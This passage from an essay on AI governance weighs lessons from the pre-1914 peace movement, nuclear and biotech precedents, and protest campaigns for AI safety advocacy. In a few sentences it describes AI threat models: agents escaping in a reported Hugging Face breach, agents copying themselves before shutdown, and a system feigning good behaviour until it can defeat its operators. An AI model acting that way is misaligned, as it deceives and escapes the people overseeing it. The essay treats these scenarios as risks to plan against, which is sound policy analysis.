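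The third case is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which Leicht thinks may be the most useful guide to how such agreements could work. Iran agreed to keep its uranium far below weapons grade, hold only a small stock of it and accept close inspection, and in return other countries lifted sanctions. China and Russia supported the deal, and Iran mostly complied. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran then gradually broke the limits.

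Leicht admits that the Iran agreement was preventive, since Iran had no bomb, but he counts it as reactive because everyone had understood the danger of nuclear weapons for decades. That reasoning makes "reactive" a very broad category. The deal also took about twenty months to negotiate after an interim agreement, and it relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had founded in 1957. Diplomats could react to Iran because that inspectorate already existed. If advocates give up on building institutions in advance, officials responding to a crisis may have no inspectors to send.

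### When there is no second chance

The peace movement's heirs got a second chance after the First World War had killed about ten million soldiers. An AI catastrophe might not leave anyone able to hold a peace conference. If Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, planning for what to do afterward is useless.

Leicht's list of crises mostly omits this case. He imagines governments reacting when superintelligence spreads to rogue actors, which assumes the governments have survived its arrival.

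His strategy can still be the better bet for someone who fears extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive treaty has a 2% chance of adoption, while a plan prepared in advance has a 30% chance, but only if a serious, survivable accident happens first. If the two would work equally well, the prepared plan is better whenever the chance of such an accident coming first is above about 7%, because 0.3 × 0.07 is roughly 0.02. Someone who thinks the first serious failure will probably cause extinction should prefer the treaty, however poor its chances.

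The likely harms differ a great deal in how much time they would leave.

Job losses from AI would leave governments the most time to respond, because they would show up in employment figures over months or years. Governments could change taxes, benefits and the law, and most of the response would be national. Leicht expects international agreements mainly if the disruption leads to mass migration.

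A cyberattack would usually leave time to respond too, though perhaps only hours to contain it. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could study what the agents had done, and OpenAI later delayed a training run after a separate escape. Officials would find it harder to respond to an attack that disabled power and communications across several countries, because they would need those systems to coordinate.

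Misuse in biology is more dangerous. An engineered disease could kill millions before anyone knew where it came from. The survivors could still tighten controls on laboratories and AI models, but they could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The response might also be slow. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared.

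Reacting fails when the loss of control is permanent. A system that could defeat its operators would gain by behaving well until it was ready, so the first clear sign might come too late. People could also lose control slowly, as companies and armies came to depend on systems they could no longer switch off. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would create a similar problem, even if no AI went rogue.

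Smaller failures may come first, such as agents that copy themselves to other computers before people shut them down. But people can draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss, as many socialist leaders did before July 1914. Leicht says a wake-up call becomes less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress. This is a problem for his strategy, which needs leaders to be shocked.

### What is ready now

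Nuclear accidents offer a better model than any of Leicht's three cases. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, though these had attracted little interest.

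The closest parallel in AI is the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. A few experts could draft its missing definitions and reporting rules in advance. Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report could give negotiators an agreed account of the facts. Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere already test models, so leaders could ask them to examine a suspect system without first creating an agency.

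MIRI's draft treaty is the most complete text available, but it is broad. It would be more useful in a crisis if MIRI also published some of its parts as separate agreements of a page or two. Leaders frightened by an escaped AI might agree within days to register large clusters of chips, even if they would never accept a ban on superintelligence.

American officials had no prepared plan for stopping Anthropic's models in June 2026, so they used export controls, which are rules about foreigners' access to technology. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would be a better tool, but the act is still a draft.

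## How much one failed movement can teach

The failure of 1914 is, on its own, very weak evidence against anyone who works as the peace societies did. Suppose someone knows of ten earlier campaigns against great dangers, two of which succeeded, and so gives a new campaign a 20% chance. Adding the peace movement makes it two successes in eleven, or about 18%. If the peace movement is so similar to AI safety that it should count three times, the estimate falls to two in thirteen, or about 15%. A donor who would fund a campaign with a 20% chance would probably still fund one with a 15% chance.

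How the movement failed can teach more than the fact that it failed. A lesson carries over if someone can trace the steps by which something went wrong before 1914 and then find the same steps in AI. The vital-interests clause and the AI companies' promises to pause meet this test, because in both cases whoever made the promise also decided when it applied.

Rich men paid for both the peace movement and the AI safety movement, but this is only a resemblance. Carnegie chose cautious trustees, who mostly paid for law and research. To draw a lesson for AI donors from his choice, someone would have to show that these donors also choose cautious people to distribute their money, and that bolder people would achieve more.

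### Was the war bad luck?

In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the political scientist Lebow (2009) thinks the First World War might have been avoidable if Franz Ferdinand and his wife had lived. Until quite recently, he writes, most historians believed that if the murders in Sarajevo had not started a war, something else would have. He partly attributes this belief to hindsight bias, the habit of judging an event more probable once it has happened. He and a colleague, Richard Herrmann, interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped end the Cold War. Almost all believed that it had to end when and how it did, but they also insisted that the steps they had worked on themselves could easily have gone differently.

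Many historians have since come to a similar view of 1914. In *Guilt or Responsibility?*, Mombauer (2015) reviews the books published around the war's centenary and finds that historians no longer consider the war inevitable. They put more weight on the choices of individuals than on alliances or arms races. Margaret MacMillan, for example, thinks leaders could have avoided a general war until Britain entered on August 4.

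Historians still disagree about whose choices mattered most. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread the responsibility among all the powers and was harder than usual on Serbia, Russia and France. Gerd Krumeich and Max Hastings still blame Germany most, while Sean McMeekin calls it Russia's war even more than Germany's. *What If World War I Had Never Happened*, The Forward's review of a later book by Lebow, contrasts his view with that of many scholars who still think this war or a similar one was probably inevitable.

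If the war was avoidable, the peace movement may have had a sound strategy and bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a general war was 5% a year without the movement and 3% with it. Over the twenty-five years from 1889 to 1914, the chance of at least one would have been about 72% without the movement and 53% with it. War would have been more likely than not even though the movement cut the annual risk by two-fifths. Someone who at first thought the movement equally likely to be this useful or completely useless should, after war broke out, still give it a 42% chance of having been useful.

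The same doubt applies to the movement's apparent successes, since Europe may also have got through its earlier crises by luck.

The lessons about what went wrong depend much less on luck. If the assassin had missed, Britain and France would still have had a treaty that let each of them decide which disputes touched its honor, and the German Peace Society would still have had its head office in Stuttgart. Anyone could have found these weaknesses in 1913 by reading the treaties and checking where the society was based.

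### Could any peace movement have stopped it?

A movement can also fail because nobody in its position could have succeeded. Mombauer thinks that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, sincerely tried to prevent the war, but that there was "no appetite for mediation in Vienna or in Berlin". Grey's government had the world's largest navy and he still could not get a conference, so a peace society was not going to get one either. The socialists had far more members and a very different strategy, and they also failed.

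When a task is this hard, failure is weak evidence of the quality of the strategy. Suppose the best possible strategy had a 5% chance of preventing the war and a poor one had a 1% chance. The movement would have failed 95% of the time with the best strategy and 99% with the poor one, so someone who knew only that it had failed could hardly tell which strategy it had used.

The movement still deserves some criticism. Its members had twenty-five years to plan what they would do in the days after an ultimatum, beyond issuing appeals, though even a good plan might not have stopped the war.

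AI safety advocates seem to have more room to succeed than the peace movement did. In July 1914, the tsar cancelled general mobilization, but the cancellation lasted a day. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the delayed training runs of 2026 show that the people in charge of AI can stop for a few weeks or months when they want to.

### Choosing a convenient past

A writer can discourage AI safety advocates by comparing them to the peace movement of 1914, or encourage them by choosing the campaign against the slave trade, which succeeded. Resemblances are easy to find in both cases, so the choice of case can determine the conclusion before anyone has looked at the evidence.

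The historian Ernest May studied how beliefs about the past shaped American foreign policy. As Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010) summarizes his argument, policymakers tend to seize on the first historical analogy that comes to mind, ignore the differences and reject evidence against it. In avoiding their predecessors' mistakes, they adopt policies that would have worked a generation earlier.

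The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to study how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam. According to Literal's *Analogies at War*, a summary of his book, three analogies can account for their choices: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. Khong thought people often pick such cases for their "superficial similarities" to the present. Hornstein (2021) quotes this passage in *Afghanistanization* and applies it to the Obama administration's use of Vietnam as a guide to Afghanistan.

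People can also use an analogy to win support for a decision. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Hitler. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, explains that Eden wanted American support for military action. Opponents of AI regulation could easily use the peace movement in the same way today, by calling supporters of regulation naive pacifists instead of arguing about AI.

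May and his Harvard colleague Richard Neustadt proposed simple remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recommends to military planners. Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. When someone brings up an analogy, they should write down at least three ways the two situations are alike and three ways they differ. They should also ask what new evidence would change their minds.

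Neustadt and May's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and this helped persuade him against it. They dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. A few months earlier Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of war in 1914, and he was determined that nobody would write a similar book about him. Many historians now doubt that the leaders of 1914 stumbled into war, but the fear of doing so probably helped Kennedy.

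AI safety resembles the peace movement in having rich donors, mostly professional leaders, and rules that exempt the most serious cases. If the United States and China agreed to binding limits on AI chips and let each other check compliance, pessimists would find it much harder to argue that rivals only sign promises that require no sacrifice. The differences between the two movements need more explanation because they support opposite conclusions.

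### How AI differs from a war between states

Companies build AI for profit. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked. This helps advocates in some ways, because a government can fine a company and its engineers can threaten to leave, whereas nobody could fine the German general staff. But profit also gives investors, employees and customers a reason to want AI development to continue, while very few people in 1914 needed a war for their daily work. Chesterman points out that users of AI have an interest in restraint but lack the leverage to bring it about, which the companies have little interest in using. On balance, the profit motive makes the advocates' task harder, because a government must first want to use its power against a popular and profitable industry.

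With AI, the danger may also come from the technology itself. A battleship did nothing until somebody ordered it to sea, so the peace movement needed only to change enough people's minds. An AI system that escaped control could do enormous harm even if everyone involved wanted to be careful. That makes the advocates' task harder, as does the lack of a clear demonstration of the danger. Nuclear diplomats could point to Hiroshima. But in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on rules for AI, the historian Röhrlich rejects the simple story that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Leaders took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority, and many thought they could not prevent the spread anyway.

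Technical research makes the advocates' task easier. AI researchers can make a model easier to control, or find a way to inspect a data center without exposing its secrets, and they do not have to win an election first. The peace movement's scholars could only study the law and the costs of war, and no laboratory discovery could have made the German war plan safe. But AI researchers' findings help only if companies use them. Some safety research has also helped make AI more capable, and a promising result can give a company an excuse to carry on developing it.

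Rivals may also share the harm. If an AI escaped from an American company, it could hurt Americans as much as anyone, so each country has a selfish reason to be careful. This reason is not entirely new, since Bloch and Angell had warned that a great war would ruin even the winner. But a government in 1914 could still hope for a quick victory with few losses, and a government that was sure its AI would escape control would have no such hope. Shared harm therefore makes the advocates' task easier, as long as leaders believe in the danger. It doesn't help when a country might expect to benefit, for example by using AI to break into its rival's power grid.

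Because of these differences, the peace movement before 1914 can teach much more about the politics of AI than about the technical work. A researcher studying what goes on inside a model, for example, has almost nothing to learn from it.

### Four technologies

Other cases resemble AI in ways the peace movement does not. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, examines how governments and experts dealt with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people had already proposed copying parts of their rules for AI, and because they differ a lot from one another. The report compares the traits that matter most for governing them:

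| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer does not give AI its own column because the answers depend on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs a lot of money and special hardware, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. Today's frontier models fit that description fairly well. If people can build dangerous models cheaply on ordinary computers, Vermeer would look to how genetic engineering is governed and be wary of copying the rules on encryption. American export controls did not keep strong encryption from people who really wanted it. They also encouraged weak "export-grade"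 versions, which contributed to security flaws that came to light as late as 2023.

Genetic engineering is the best precedent for a pause. In the 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and many of them stopped certain experiments because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. Universities and companies everywhere observed the pause until 1975, when about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for starting again. Vermeer thinks the pause worked because the community was small, agreed that the risks were real, and kept to technical questions of safety.

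Later efforts to hold back the editing of human embryos went worse. They raised ethical questions and involved many more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. The scientist received a three-year prison sentence.

Vermeer concludes that a pause in AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, and many of them ignored it. But Vermeer wrote before the heads of the leading companies called for slower development in September 2026, so there may now be more agreement. Vermeer also admits that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them", and Vermeer's four cases are too few to show how often any kind of rule works.

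Another technological case is more closely connected to the peace movement. Chesterman describes a book by the historian Waqar Zaidi about British and American internationalists who, between 1920 and 1950, wanted to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Some hoped for an international air force, but the United Nations Charter only committed members to negotiate agreements on lending their own forces to the Security Council, and they have never concluded one. Governments did accept more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy. Like the peace movement, these internationalists got useful institutions but could not get governments to hand over their most important weapons, and this second case makes the pattern more convincing.

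### How much can protesters change?

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at campaigners instead of rules. It covers protests over six kinds of technology, chosen because their developers' motives, or the reasons for holding them back, were something like those in AI. For each outcome, Harrison estimated how likely it was with the protests, how likely it would have been without them, and the difference between the two:

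| Outcome | Effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Arms treaties after the American nuclear freeze campaign | 5–15 |
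| Stricter international rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from 1990 | 1–10 |

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case and says important facts may be missing. Harrison has also taken part in AI protests, but tried to limit the effect of personal bias. The bigger problem is that the study looked for cases where protests seemed to have worked, so it can show that protesters sometimes win but not how often. A study of the peace movement alone has the opposite problem, because it covers only a failure and so can't show how often movements succeed.

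Harrison's estimates are highest for a single experiment or the policy of one country or region, and lowest for agreements between countries, which would include a treaty on advanced AI. A low estimate may still be enough for someone who fears extinction, because raising the chance of a good treaty by even five percentage points would be worth a great deal.

Genetically modified crops are probably the best match for AI's commercial side. Large companies expected big profits, and the American biotechnology industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. European opinion still turned against the crops within a few years, without any disaster, helped by the unrelated scare over mad cow disease. Protesters talked more about injustice than risk. In *Go Mobilize*, a longer study of these protests, Harrison asks whether AI protesters could bring about a pause led by the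 United States. A pause would have to do more than the European halt did, because Europeans could keep the crops out of their own fields while Americans went on planting them, but could not protect themselves in the same way from an AI that escaped from an American data center.

### Is 2026 a new 1914?

Comparing today's great powers to those of 1914 has become popular. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, published on November 4, 2026, the historian Odd Arne Westad returns to the argument of *The Coming Storm* and says the world resembles that of 1912 or 1913 "in too many ways for comfort". Countries that gained most from globalization have turned against it because others are catching up. New powers are rising, and terrorism crosses borders, as it did when a Bosnian Serb shot Franz Ferdinand.

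Westad thinks the Cold War is a poor comparison because the world now has several competing powers. Westad also rejects a comparison with 1939, because people today have not just lived through a world war and a global depression, which produced much of the hatred of the 1930s. Westad adds that no two situations are alike.

The host, James Lindsay, drew three lessons in an accompanying article, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*. Lindsay writes that today's world looks troublingly like Europe before 1914, that wars can begin without leaders choosing them, and that governments should end small conflicts before they grow. The second lesson is the most doubtful. Several of the historians in Mombauer's review insist that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were doing. Lindsay also repeats Westad's observation that some of them thought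 war would be better sooner than later, which strongly suggests that they chose it.

Lindsay's article mentions AI in only one clause. Lindsay notes how quickly events moved in 1914, then adds that information now travels instantly and that AI "increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach". The article does not discuss AI companies, the risk of losing control of AI, or the peace movement. Its argument still matters to AI safety advocates because a war between the United States and China would end most cooperation on AI.

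But the remark about decisions is too vague to test against 1914. The effect would depend on which decisions leaders hand over, how fast the systems act, and whether a person can still stop them. The Kaiser and the tsar both had second thoughts in July 1914, and an automated system could make a crisis worse by acting before leaders had time for them. It could also make a crisis better if leaders could switch it off, since the Kaiser never found a way to stop Falkenhayn.
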